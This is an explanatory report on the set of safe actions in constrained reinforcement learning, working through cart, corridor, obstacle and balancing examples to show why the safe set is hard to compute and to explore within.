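# The set of safe actions in constrained reinforcement learning, and why random exploration within it is hard

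## Why does an agent that learns by trial need to know which actions are safe?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them out and measuring the results. Researchers use it for tasks such as controlling robots, drones and vehicles, where some trials can end in a crash. Constrained reinforcement learning adds rules that the program must follow while it pursues its goal. In the strictest version, the rules must hold at every moment, even while the program is still learning, so it may try only those actions after which it can still follow the rules forever. These actions make up the safe action set. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, identified the complexity of this set as the main difficulty in exploring safely.

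The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation (for a car, perhaps its position and speed), and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number that scores the step. The number is called a reward if larger is better and a cost if smaller is better, and reversing the sign turns one into the other. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Most of the theory assumes that the agent sees the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) presents this as a simplification of the general case, where the agent sees only part of it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) recommends the method where people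 know what they want but not how to get it, as in chess, where the aim is clear but the moves that achieve it are hard to find.

A good policy keeps the total cost low over the long run. Zanon and Gros write this total as

J(π) = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …],

where ℓₖ is the cost at step k and E stands for the average over chance. The discount factor γ is typically a number below one, so that later costs count for less. A second quantity, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the cost of taking action a in state s now, plus the discounted cost to expect afterwards if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Pressing the accelerator may be cheap now and expensive later, and Q counts both. An agent that knew Q exactly would only have to pick the action with the smallest value in each state.

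The agent does not know Q at the start and has to estimate it from experience. If it always took the action that currently looks best, it would never learn the values of the others, so it must sometimes try them. This is called exploration. Zanon and Gros consider it necessary because, without data from actions that depart from the current policy, the learning problem is generally not well posed.

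### Random exploration in a box

Agents usually explore by adding randomness to their choice of actions. OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, which documents an algorithm for continuous actions such as forces and angles, describes two common methods. For the first 10,000 steps, by default, the agent ignores its policy and draws actions uniformly from all the valid ones. After that, it computes the action its policy prescribes and adds Gaussian noise, a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Developers switch the noise off to measure how well the policy performs. When the agent has only a finite list of actions, it usually follows the ε-greedy strategy, picking from the list at random with some small probability ε and otherwise taking the action that looks best.

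An action is "valid" here if each of its components lies between a lower and an upper limit, so the valid actions form a box. Gymnasium, a software library that provides standard environments for reinforcement learning, samples each component of a box independently, as the Farama Foundation's *Fundamental Spaces* explains. A robot arm with six motors therefore needs six separate random numbers, and a seventh motor would need one more. If Gaussian noise pushes a component past its limit, the program can set it back to the limit, which makes the action valid again. Sampling and correcting actions is this simple because the permitted range of one motor doesn't depend on the state or on what the other motors are doing.

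Sampling from a finite list of actions is nearly as easy. The user can supply a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which actions are currently feasible, and the library samples uniformly from the actions marked with a one. The mask still has to be filled in correctly, and the library doesn't support masks for boxes.

Random exploration can damage a real machine. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter learning to hover, which may crash constantly under the ε-greedy strategy, especially if the probability of a random action is high. They also point out that an agent without prior knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, a problem that tuning ε cannot remove. The action-value function will eventually reflect the penalty for a crash in the value of the decision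 that caused it, but only after the crash has happened.

### Two meanings of "constrained"

The obvious fix is to add a safety constraint to the learning problem. Researchers do this in two quite different ways, both called constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

The more common way is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a separate cost c for whatever is undesirable, and the agent maximises its expected total reward subject to

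E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience. The expected cost has the same form as the expected reward, so an algorithm can add the two together with a weight and reuse the existing machinery. New work still starts here: *SGPC* (2026), for instance, poses safe reinforcement learning as the maximisation of expected reward under a limit on expected cumulative cost.

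A limit on a total is exactly right for some purposes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention an electric car whose energy use, summed over the journey, must stay below what the battery holds. Only the sum matters there. For collisions, the same formula gives odd results. If each crash adds 1 to the total and the limit is 0.1 per journey, then, ignoring the discount, a policy that crashes on one journey in ten is allowed. Discounting also makes later crashes count for less. With γ = 0.9, a crash at step 50 adds 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

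A larger penalty for crashing discourages crashes but does not forbid them. Zanon and Gros write that reinforcement learning usually relies on heavy penalties, and that the resulting policy tends to avoid violations, typically without a strict guarantee.

The other way is to require that the constraint hold at every step. Zanon and Gros write this as ξ(s, a) ≤ 0, where ξ might measure how far the machine has intruded into forbidden space. Ideally, the inequality holds with probability one in every state the agent can reach. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that a limit on expected cost is weaker than this. Many algorithms that respect such a limit do not by themselves guarantee that any particular run is safe.

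In theory, the designer can close the gap by setting d to zero. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact to state hard constraints in the familiar format, but it applies the requirement only to the finished policy. It assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment, where violations hurt nobody, and it does not address safe exploration. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states that, when learning with deep neural networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never runs a policy that breaks the constraints during training.

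Zanon and Gros require the constraints to hold both while the agent explores and while it uses what it has learned, and this report uses "constrained" in that sense. The requirement comes from applications where the agent cannot simply try again after a failure. Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment, and Kushwaha and Biron add drones in unknown surroundings and machines that work near people. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when an agent cannot recover by itself after a catastrophic action. For example, a rover that has flipped onto its back cannot right itself. Training in a simulator helps only as far as the simulator resembles the machine, and one reason to let a controller keep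 learning after installation is that its model is inaccurate.

### Disturbances, polytopes and optimisation

A constraint that must always hold has to hold under bad luck as well. Engineers handle bad luck by splitting the next state into a prediction and an error:

s′ = f(s, a) + w.

Here f is a model of the machine, and w stands for everything the model leaves out, such as gusts of wind, a slope in the road or worn brakes. The disturbance set, W, contains every error the designer allows for, and a constraint is robust if it holds for each of them. W has to be bounded, because if w followed a bell curve, a gust of any strength would have some chance of occurring, and no distance from a wall would be completely safe for a drone. Zanon and Gros note that their constraints can hold with certainty only if the random effects are bounded. W must also be large enough to cover the errors that actually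 occur, or the guarantee is false, but a set that is too large may leave the agent with no safe action.

Exploration noise is random, like the disturbance, but the agent generates the noise itself and can check the resulting action before taking it. The agent learns of the disturbance only after acting.

Polytopes come up often in this subject. A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides and no dents, like a cut gemstone in three dimensions or a convex polygon in the plane. Each side comes from one linear inequality, such as 2x + y ≤ 3, and the whole region can be described by listing either the inequalities or the corners. A box is a polytope that is especially easy to sample, because each coordinate can be drawn independently. Suppose that braking and steering each run from 0 to 1, and that the tyres lose their grip, roughly, when the two add up to more than 1.2. This extra inequality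 cuts a corner off the square. At full braking the driver can steer by at most 0.2, whereas without braking the whole range is available. If the agent still draws the two numbers independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, 32 per cent of its draws land in the missing corner.

The other is the optimisation problem with constraints. It consists of some variables to choose, an objective to make as small as possible, and conditions that the choice must satisfy. Gros and Zanon (2021), in *RL and MPC*, write such problems in the standard form:

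minimise Φ(x) subject to g(x) = 0 and h(x) ≤ 0.

A choice of x that satisfies all the conditions is feasible. If no such choice exists, the problem is infeasible. In the tyre example, x is the pair of braking and steering values, Φ might be the time needed to round a bend, and h contains the limits on grip and on each control. Software for such problems returns only one best feasible point, but exploration would need something closer to a description of all the feasible points. Robust model predictive control, the planning method that Zanon and Gros combine with reinforcement learning, solves a problem of this kind at every step, with margins for the disturbances.

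### A car that has broken no rule

The tyre limit is at least easy to check, because it is a momentary constraint, one that depends only on the present state and action. Most rules that people would write down for a machine have this form, but obeying them one moment at a time is not enough to ensure safety.

Suppose a car is driving on a straight road that ends at a wall, and its distance to the wall must not be negative. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v takes at least v²/16 metres, or 25 metres at this speed. The wall is 30 metres away, so full braking would still stop the car 5 metres short of it.

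An agent exploring in the ordinary way draws a braking strength uniformly between 0 and 8 and holds it for one second. If it draws 0, the car rolls 20 metres and is then 10 metres from the wall, undamaged and still on the road. But it needs 25 metres to stop, so even with the brakes fully on from that instant, it will hit the wall about half a second later at more than 15 metres per second. Any draw below about 5.7 also leads to a collision, which makes roughly seven draws in ten fatal. Checking the rule at the beginning and end of that second would not catch any of them, because the car has not yet crashed.

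Kushwaha and Biron distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints from the largest feasible set. The car 10 metres from the wall satisfies the constraints but is outside the feasible set, because no later action can prevent the crash. Gros and Zanon call the set of safe actions "intrinsically predictive", since whether an action is safe depends on what the agent will still be able to do later.

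## What exactly makes an action safe?

Zanon and Gros express this dependence on the future in a formula. With slightly simplified notation, the safe action set in a state s₀ is

An action a₀ is safe in state s₀ if there are later actions a₁, a₂, … such that the states and actions satisfy the constraint C sₖ + D aₖ + c ≤ 0 at every step k, whatever value w takes in the set W. The set of safe actions in s₀ is therefore A(s₀) = { a₀ | there exist a₁, a₂, … such that C sₖ + D aₖ + c ≤ 0 for all w ∈ W }.

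The set contains every action a₀ that meets the condition after the vertical bar. The agent is about to take a₀, and its later actions a₁, a₂ and so on are the continuation. The matrices C and D (tables of fixed numbers) and the list of constants c express the rules as linear inequalities, one per row. The state sₖ at step k depends on the previous state, action and disturbance through the model sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) + wₖ, and Zanon and Gros take f to be linear as well. The inequalities must hold at every step k = 0, 1, 2, … and for every sequence of disturbances from the disturbance set W, which Zanon and Gros estimate from the disturbances observed so far.

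The members of A(s₀) are single actions, not plans. An action a₀ belongs to the set if at least one suitable sequence of later actions exists, even if most other sequences would end in a crash.

The inequality for k = 0 is the momentary constraint, which the car satisfied even when it was already bound to crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) therefore describes the safe set by inequalities that typically differ from those of the momentary constraint. A designer usually knows the momentary inequalities, because they are the rules themselves, but has to work out the ones that describe the safe set.

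### A cart and a wall

A small example shows how the two differ in numbers. A cart is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. At each step the agent chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1, a gust adds w, and the cart moves:

v′ = v + a + w, d′ = d − v′.

The rule is d ≥ 0, so a cart that stops exactly at the wall has not broken it. The speed may become negative, because the cart then rolls away from the wall and has nothing behind it to hit. In the notation of Zanon and Gros, the state is the pair (d, v) and the three rows of inequalities are −d ≤ 0, a − 1 ≤ 0 and −a − 1 ≤ 0.

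Suppose first that there are no gusts, d = 6 and v = 3. After one step the distance is 3 − a, which is at least 2 for every permitted a. Checking the momentary constraint at the next step therefore still allows every action from −1 to 1.

Braking as hard as possible from the second step on stops the cart soonest, so a first action is safe if the cart can then stop in time. With a = 0, the speeds are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the cart covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, exactly the distance it has. With a = 0.1, the speeds are 3.1, 2.1 and 1.1, which add up to 6.3, so the cart hits the wall at the third step. The safe action set is [−1, 0], half of what the momentary constraint allows.

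Which actions a safety check excludes depends on how many steps ahead it looks. Looking one step ahead excludes nothing, looking two steps ahead excludes only accelerations above 0.5, and looking three steps ahead excludes everything above 0. An agent that checks two steps would accept a = 0.5 and then end up touching the wall at a speed of 2.5. Three steps are enough in this state, but a faster cart farther away would need more, so no fixed number works for every state.

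Now let the gusts range from −0.5 to 0.5. In the worst case, each gust pushes the cart towards the wall, so full braking slows it by only 0.5 per step. At d = 6 and v = 2, all accelerations were safe without gusts, because even a = 1 gives speeds of 3, 2 and 1. With gusts, only accelerations of −0.3 or below are safe, because a = −0.3 gives worst-case speeds of 2.2, 1.7, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 6. At v = 3, even full braking gives worst-case speeds of 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 7.5, so no action is safe.

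| Speed at d = 6 | Gusts | Actions that keep d ≥ 0 at the next step | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | none | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| 2 | up to 0.5 | [−1, 1] | [−1, −0.3] |
| 3 | up to 0.5 | [−1, 1] | none |

The cart may avoid a crash even when its safe set is empty. If the agent brakes fully from d = 6 and v = 3, the cart reaches the wall only if nearly all the gusts are close to the maximum. If the gusts were independent and uniformly distributed, this would happen in about two runs out of a thousand. The robust definition still rules the state out because a crash is possible, however unlikely.

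For this reason, some researchers use a less strict definition. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action viable if it leads to a viable state, meaning one from which failure is avoided with high probability over a limited number of steps. With a 1 per cent tolerance for failure, this definition could allow the cart at speed 3. It would also allow two crashes in a thousand runs, which Zanon and Gros's definition rules out.

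### Fixed plans and plans that react

The formula can be read in two ways. It requires later actions a₁, a₂, … to exist and then lets the disturbances vary, so taken literally, the later actions are numbers chosen in advance that must work for every sequence of gusts. In the other reading, the agent sees the new state before each action and can respond to it, as a real agent does. For the cart, both readings give the same safe set, because full braking is the best continuation whatever the gusts do. With a limit on each side, no single action is best against every gust, so the two readings can give different safe sets.

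Take a vehicle in a corridor whose position x changes by

x′ = x + a + w, with |x| ≤ 2, |a| ≤ 2 and |w| ≤ 1.

An agent that reacts to the vehicle's position x can keep the vehicle inside the corridor forever. At each step, the agent chooses a = −x, which would return the vehicle to the middle, and the gust then moves it at most 1 away. From x = 0, every first action between −1 and 1 is safe because the gust cannot carry the vehicle past 2, and the agent can steer back from anywhere in the corridor.

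With a fixed sequence, the position after k steps is the starting position plus the sum of k planned actions and the sum of k gusts. The gusts can add up to anything between −k and k, a range of length 2k, and the planned actions can shift this range but not shrink it. The corridor is 4 wide, so the range just fits after two steps if the first two actions cancel. After three steps it is 6 long and doesn't fit. So no fixed sequence can guarantee safety for more than two steps, and under the literal reading every action in every state is unsafe, even though the vehicle is easy to control.

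Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) describe the same divide among planning methods in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*. Open-loop methods look for a single sequence of actions. Kerrigan and Maciejowski judge these methods too conservative because they often severely underestimate what is feasible. Feedback methods look for a policy, which consists of one first action, since the agent knows the current state, and a rule for each later step that chooses an action based on the state reached by then.

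Rules are harder to search for than numbers because, as Kerrigan and Maciejowski note, the feedback problem has infinitely many dimensions and nobody can solve it directly. For linear systems with polytope constraints, and under some conditions on the cost, a planner can instead assign a separate action sequence to each extreme disturbance sequence, meaning one in which every disturbance is a corner of the disturbance set. The number of these disturbance sequences typically grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In the corridor, each gust has two extremes, so a ten-step plan has to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences.

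Each later action in such a plan may depend on past disturbances but not on future ones. If later actions could depend on gusts that have not yet blown, the safe set might be too large. Suppose the corridor narrows to |x| ≤ 0.5 from the second step on. Starting from x = 0 with a first action of 0, an agent that knew every gust in advance could cancel each one exactly and stay in the middle. An agent that learns of each gust only afterwards cannot be sure of staying inside the corridor, because the next gust alone can spread the vehicle's position over a range of length 2, and the corridor is only 1 wide.

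Gros and Zanon (2019) define safe actions by the states that can follow them, in the two-part paper *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (NMPC is nonlinear model predictive control). They take all the states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s, apply a back-up policy πˢ to each of them, collect all the states that may follow next, and repeat. This gives a set Xₖ of reachable states for each step k. The action a is safe if it satisfies the constraints now and if some πˢ exists that satisfies them in every state of Xₖ, for all k ≥ 1. As in the earlier formula, the policy must be chosen before the disturbances are known, but it is a rule for choosing an action in each state rather than a list of numbers. In the corridor, πˢ(x) = −x keeps X₂, X₃ and all later sets within [−1, 1], so every first action from −1 to 1 passes the test.

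In the second part, Gros and Zanon add that the back-up policy should ideally be the policy the agent is learning. For computational reasons, though, engineers typically choose it in advance to stabilise the system. If they choose badly, the test rejects some safe actions, after which another policy would have kept the system within its constraints.

Zanon and Gros themselves plan with feedback, although their formula for A(s₀) doesn't show it. Their robust MPC computes a planned path that ignores disturbances, and assumes that at each later step the agent will correct the planned action by −K e, where e is the gap between the actual and the planned state and K is a fixed gain. In the corridor, the largest possible gap then follows the recursion

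eₖ₊₁ = (1 − K) eₖ + 1, with e₀ = 0 and K between 0 and 1.

With K = 0 there is no correction, and the gap grows by 1 at each step, as with a fixed sequence. With K = 1 the gap stays at 1. With K = 0.4 it grows from 1 to 1.6, 1.96 and then 2.18, so after four steps it no longer fits even if the planned path runs down the middle. Any K from 0.5 to 1 keeps the gap at or below 2. So the definition that suits the rest of the paper is the one that lets the continuation react.

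A controller that replans at every step also reacts, even if each plan is a fixed sequence. But replanning does not fix the literal definition, which requires the current plan to guarantee safety, because a fixed plan does not account for later replanning.

### Checking only the next step

Once the continuation may react, the definition has a much shorter form. Let S be the safe state set, the set of all states in which at least one action is safe. An action a is safe in state s exactly if

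1. it satisfies the constraints now, and
2. f(s, a) + w lies in S for every w in W.

The second condition requires every possible next state to be a safe state. No later action appears in it.

To see why the two definitions agree, suppose first that a is safe in the original sense. Then some policy satisfies the constraints after a, whatever the disturbances. After the first disturbance, the same policy still satisfies the constraints from the resulting state. The policy's action in that state is therefore safe, so the state belongs to S. This holds for every disturbance, so all possible next states are in S.

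Now suppose that a satisfies the constraints and that every possible next state is in S. Each of these states has a safe action and a policy that continues from it. These policies may differ between states, but the agent sees which state has occurred before it chooses, so it can follow the policy for that state. Together they form a single policy that works after a, so a is safe.

The second half of the argument fails for fixed sequences. After the action 0 at x = 0 in the corridor, the vehicle is somewhere between −1 and 1. From any such position x, the fixed sequence of −x followed by 0 is safe for two more steps. But this sequence depends on x, so no single sequence is safe for all three steps.

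For the cart, the one-step form requires comparing two numbers instead of checking endlessly many steps. Without gusts, a cart at speed v can stop if its distance is at least (v − 1) + (v − 2) + …, counting only positive terms. With gusts, the terms are (v − 0.5) + (v − 1) + …. At d = 6 and v = 2, the action −0.3 leads to a speed between 1.2 and 2.2. The worst next state has speed 2.2 and distance 3.8, and the distance needed is 1.7 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 3.8, so the cart can stop with no distance to spare, as the earlier calculation showed. With a = 0, the worst next state has speed 2.5 and distance 3.5, but stopping would take a distance of 5.

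*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) uses this form for linear systems with bounded disturbances. It defines the permitted actions in a state as those that carry the system into the safe state set for every disturbance. Rungger and Tabuada point out that any feedback rule that enforces the constraints selects only these actions. The one-step test therefore rejects no action that a safe policy could have used. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) likewise concludes that, in systems without disturbances, choosing actions that lead into the safe state set is necessary and sufficient for avoiding failure.

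The continuation that made an action safe has to remain available as a way out, but the agent doesn't have to follow it. After a safe action the next state is in S, so it has at least one safe action, and the agent may choose any safe action there. This freedom makes exploration possible. Without gusts, the cart at d = 6 and v = 3 can pick an action at random from its safe set, [−1, 0]. If it picks −0.4, it is then at distance 3.4 with speed 2.6, where the safe set runs from −1 to about −0.47, and it can pick at random again. The agent needs a new safe set at each step because the old one would have allowed actions that now end in a crash.

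### The safe state set

Control theorists call S the maximal robust controlled invariant set, where "invariant" means that an agent that starts in the set can stay in it. Rungger and Tabuada also list the names "infinite reachable set" and "discriminating kernel", and reinforcement learning researchers often call it the "viability kernel".

The safe actions depend on S, and S consists of the states that have safe actions. This looks circular, but the definition determines S uniquely because it requires the set to be maximal. Invariance alone would not be enough. Without gusts, the stationary carts with d ≥ 0 form an invariant set, since each can choose a = 0 and stay where it is, but many moving carts are safe as well. The union of two invariant sets is also invariant, because an agent that starts in one of them can stay in it. S is therefore the union of all invariant sets that respect the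 constraints, which is the largest such set. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that S also satisfies the one-step condition exactly, meaning that it consists of the permitted states from which some action leads back into S with probability one.

Their proof has to deal with the case where an agent can avoid failure for any given number of steps by choosing its first action to suit that number, but no first action works for ever. Suppose a vehicle 1 metre from a wall must choose a speed once and keep it, and any speed above 0 and up to 1 metre per step is permitted. A speed of 1/N metres per step keeps it from passing the wall for N steps, but every permitted speed takes it through the wall eventually. If 0 is also permitted, that speed works for every N. Wang and Zhang exclude this case by assuming that the range of actions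 is bounded and includes its end points, that the permitted states include their boundary, and that the chances of reaching different next states vary continuously with the state and action. The sets of actions that are safe for one step, two steps, three steps and so on are then nested and never empty, and at least one action belongs to all of them.

An action that keeps the agent inside S can still be irreversible. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives a toy example of a spaceship that moves among numbered states, of which 1, 2 and 3 are safe. Once in state 3, the spaceship can stay safe forever but can never return to states 1 or 2. An exploring agent that takes only safe actions will avoid failure, but it may lose access to states from which it could have learned more.

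A designer may want to permit fewer actions than the safe set contains, for example for simplicity, but not every subset of the safe state–action pairs guarantees safety. Massiani and colleagues describe a constraint as a collection of permitted state–action pairs. It guarantees safety if every pair leads to a state for which the collection still contains an action. For the cart without gusts at d = 6 and v = 3, the action 0 leads to d = 3 and v = 3, where full braking is the only safe action. If the designer removes full braking from the collection for that state, the earlier action 0 is no longer acceptable, although it belongs to the true safe set.

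*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) links S to recursive feasibility, the property that a problem that is solvable now will remain solvable at every later step. S is the largest set of states in which the problem of avoiding failure has this property.

Once S is known, an agent can test an action by checking only its possible next states. The boundary of S already accounts for the infinite future, but someone has to find that boundary first. For the cart, it is a short formula for the stopping distance. For most kinds of constraint sets, Rungger and Tabuada call computing it an open problem, even when the system is linear. In their 2021 lecture, Gros and Zanon rate computing the safe action set "as hard as" dynamic programming, the general method of solving a decision problem by working backwards through all its states.

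## Why does the safe set have a complicated shape?

The cart's safe action set is a single interval, and a short formula gives its upper end. Machines with several motors, obstacles to avoid and more than two state variables can have safe sets that are much harder to describe than the rules that define them. Zanon and Gros use linear constraints and a linear model, which is about the simplest case, and the safe set can still be complicated. Some of this complexity appears even in a plan of two or three steps.

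### Eliminating the later actions

Suppose the model and constraints are linear and the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Every state in the plan is then a linear function of the planned actions, so each constraint becomes a linear inequality in those actions. The plans that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope with one dimension for each component of each action. For a machine with six motors and a ten-step plan, this polytope has 60 dimensions.

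The agent needs only the first six variables, which describe its first action. A first action is acceptable if it begins at least one plan in the polytope, so the designer has to eliminate the other 54 variables. Geometrically, this means projecting the 60-dimensional polytope onto six dimensions. The projection is convex, meaning that the average of two acceptable first actions is also acceptable, because averaging their two plans step by step gives a plan that satisfies the same linear inequalities.

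The cart shows how elimination works. At distance 6 and speed 3, without gusts, its distances after one, two and three steps are

3 − a₀, −2a₀ − a₁ and −3 − 3a₀ − 2a₁ − a₂.

None of them may be negative, and each action must lie between −1 and 1, which makes nine inequalities. The best-known way to remove a variable is Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It sorts the inequalities containing the variable into lower and upper bounds, then requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound. The only lower bound on a₂ is −1, and the upper bounds are 1 and −3 − 3a₀ − 2a₁. So a suitable a₂ exists exactly when 3a₀ + 2a₁ ≤ −2. Removing a₁ in the same way gives a₀ ≤ 0.5 and a₀ ≤ 0. With the original limits, there are now five inequalities on a₀, but −1 ≤ a₀ and a₀ ≤ 0 imply the others.

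This example stays small because each later action has just one lower bound. In general, removing a variable requires pairing every lower bound on it with every upper bound. If m inequalities divide evenly between the two kinds, this produces m²/4 new ones. In the worst case, 40 inequalities become 400 after one removal, 40,000 after two, and 400 million after three.

Most of these inequalities are usually redundant, like a₀ ≤ 0.5 for the cart. An algorithm can test an inequality by making its left-hand side as large as the other inequalities allow. If the maximum is still within the limit, the inequality can be removed. Each test is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently. But 40,000 inequalities need 40,000 tests, and the algorithm has to remove redundant inequalities after eliminating each variable to keep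 the list short.

Cleaning up does not always help. Tiwary (2008), in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*, points out that the intermediate polytopes can have exponentially many facets even when the final one has few. Tiwary also proved that no method can always list the final facets efficiently unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt this. A method counts as efficient here if its running time is reasonable for the combined size of the input and output, which allows more time when the list of facets is long. A program can list the facets efficiently if the directions of the eliminated variables have no special alignment with the polytope.

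The answer itself can also be enormous. Imagine a machine with n joints, all in position 0. The first action moves joint i by aᵢ in either direction, and the second must bring every joint back to 0. Each joint has one motor for each direction, and a shared battery limits the sum of all the return movements to 1. The second action has 2n components, none of which may be negative, so with the battery limit there are 2n + 1 inequalities. The safe first actions are those with

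|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ| ≤ 1.

This polytope has 2ⁿ facets, one for each combination of signs. With three joints, seven inequalities produce the eight faces of an octahedron. With twenty joints, 41 inequalities produce 1,048,576 facets, none of them redundant.

Describing the whole set is hard, but checking a single action is still easy here, since it only requires adding up absolute values. Checking a single point is also easy for shadows in general. As Tiwary notes, it can be done by solving one linear program, which here means looking for the rest of a plan.

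Disturbances make the safe set harder to compute if the agent may react to them. For a fixed sequence of actions, the worst disturbances only tighten each inequality by a fixed margin. A plan that reacts needs a separate action for each possible sequence of gusts so far, so in the corridor of the previous section, a ten-step plan has 1,022 later actions to eliminate instead of nine.

### Obstacles can split the set

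Linear constraints keep the state on one side of each of several flat boundaries. An obstacle is different, because the agent may pass it on either side. Suppose a vehicle is two steps away from an obstacle. Its sideways position y starts at 0 and changes by

y′ = y + a, with |a| ≤ 1.

After two steps, the vehicle must have |y| ≥ 1.5 to miss the obstacle. The second action can move it at most 1 sideways, so the first must move it at least 0.5 to one side. The safe set for the first action therefore consists of [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], with a gap between them. Swerving 0.5 to either side is safe, but the average of those two actions is driving straight, which leaves the vehicle unable to avoid the obstacle.

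Gusts widen the gap. If each gust moves the vehicle sideways by up to 0.2, the first swerve must be at least 0.9. A swerve of 0.9 followed by a second action of 1 would move the vehicle 1.9 without wind, and two opposing gusts can reduce that to exactly 1.5. The safe set therefore shrinks to [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1].

A narrower obstacle may leave no gap in the set of safe first actions. If the vehicle only needs |y| ≥ 1, every first action is safe, because the second action can still move the vehicle far enough to at least one side. The set of safe two-step plans is still split into two parts, since a plan that stays in the middle fails, but every first action begins a plan in at least one of them. Whether an obstacle splits the safe action set therefore depends on the obstacle's size and distance and on the vehicle's agility.

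With several obstacles, the number of pieces can grow quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes permitted regions made of several separate polytopes with obstacles cut out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead represents the forbidden region as a union of polytopes. It then computes the states from which some sequence of disturbances can force the system into that region within k steps, whatever the agent does. For a linear model with an invertible state matrix, these states also form a finite union of polytopes.

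The next state is outside a polytope only if it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities. Li and colleagues' program uses a yes-or-no variable for each inequality to select which one is violated, and it must solve the resulting problem again at every step. With ten rectangular obstacles, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to select one side of each. Good software rules out most of these without trying each one, but it cannot treat the safe set as one convex region.

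Nonlinear motion can split the safe set into separate pieces even without obstacles. Suppose a drone loses height a² when it tilts by a, and it must descend by at least 0.25 to pass under a bridge. Tilting left or right by at least 0.5 is safe, but any smaller tilt is unsafe. Zanon and Gros avoid such splits by replacing the true constraints with stricter linear ones and treating any nonlinearity as part of the disturbance. In the swerve example, a designer using this method would have to decide in advance on which side the vehicle should pass.

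### Looking ahead without end

So far, the plans have had a fixed length. As the cart showed, this can make the set too large, unless the plan must also end in a terminal set, from which a known controller can carry on. The exact answer requires S, the safe state set. Control theorists compute it with a recursion that Rungger and Tabuada credit to Dimitri Bertsekas:

R₀ = all states that satisfy the constraints,

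Rᵢ₊₁ is the set of all states s in R₀ that have a permitted action a such that f(s, a) + w lies in Rᵢ for every w in W.

Each pass removes the states from which no action is certain to lead back into the current set. R₁ contains the states from which the agent can satisfy the constraints for one more step, R₂ contains the states from which it can do so for two more steps, and so on. If a pass removes nothing, no later pass will either, and the remaining set is S.

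For the cart without gusts, pass i removes the states with

d < i·v − i(i + 1)/2.

The first pass removes states with d < v − 1, the second those with d < 2v − 3, and the third those with d < 3v − 6. Each condition adds a straight edge to the boundary. If the cart's speed may not exceed 5, the fifth pass removes nothing new, so the recursion ends with four sloping edges. Without a speed limit it never ends, because every pass removes new states at high enough speeds. Shorter time steps also add edges. The car from the first section needs 2.5 seconds of full braking to stop from 20 metres per second, so its stopping boundary has about 25 edges if the agent acts every tenth of a second and about 250 if it acts every hundredth.

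A speed limit does not always make the recursion finite. Consider an unstable machine, such as a pole that the agent balances upright, in the simplified form

x′ = 2x + a, with |x| ≤ 3 and |a| ≤ 1.

The lean x doubles at every step unless the agent corrects it. From x = 1, full correction gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can hold the pole there for ever. From any larger x, the pole leans further at each step whatever the agent does. S is therefore [−1, 1], but the recursion approaches it without ever arriving:

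| Pass | Largest lean left when unsafe states are removed | Largest lean reached when safe states are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.9375 |

If the designer stops after four passes, the remaining set still contains states that lead to failure. At x = 1, the action −0.9 leads to 1.1, which is inside the set. Even with full correction from then on, the lean grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2, which breaks the constraint. For this reason, *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) calls the intermediate sets "not very useful" for control. Li and colleagues also stop their recursion after a finite number of steps, which they choose to be sufficiently large.

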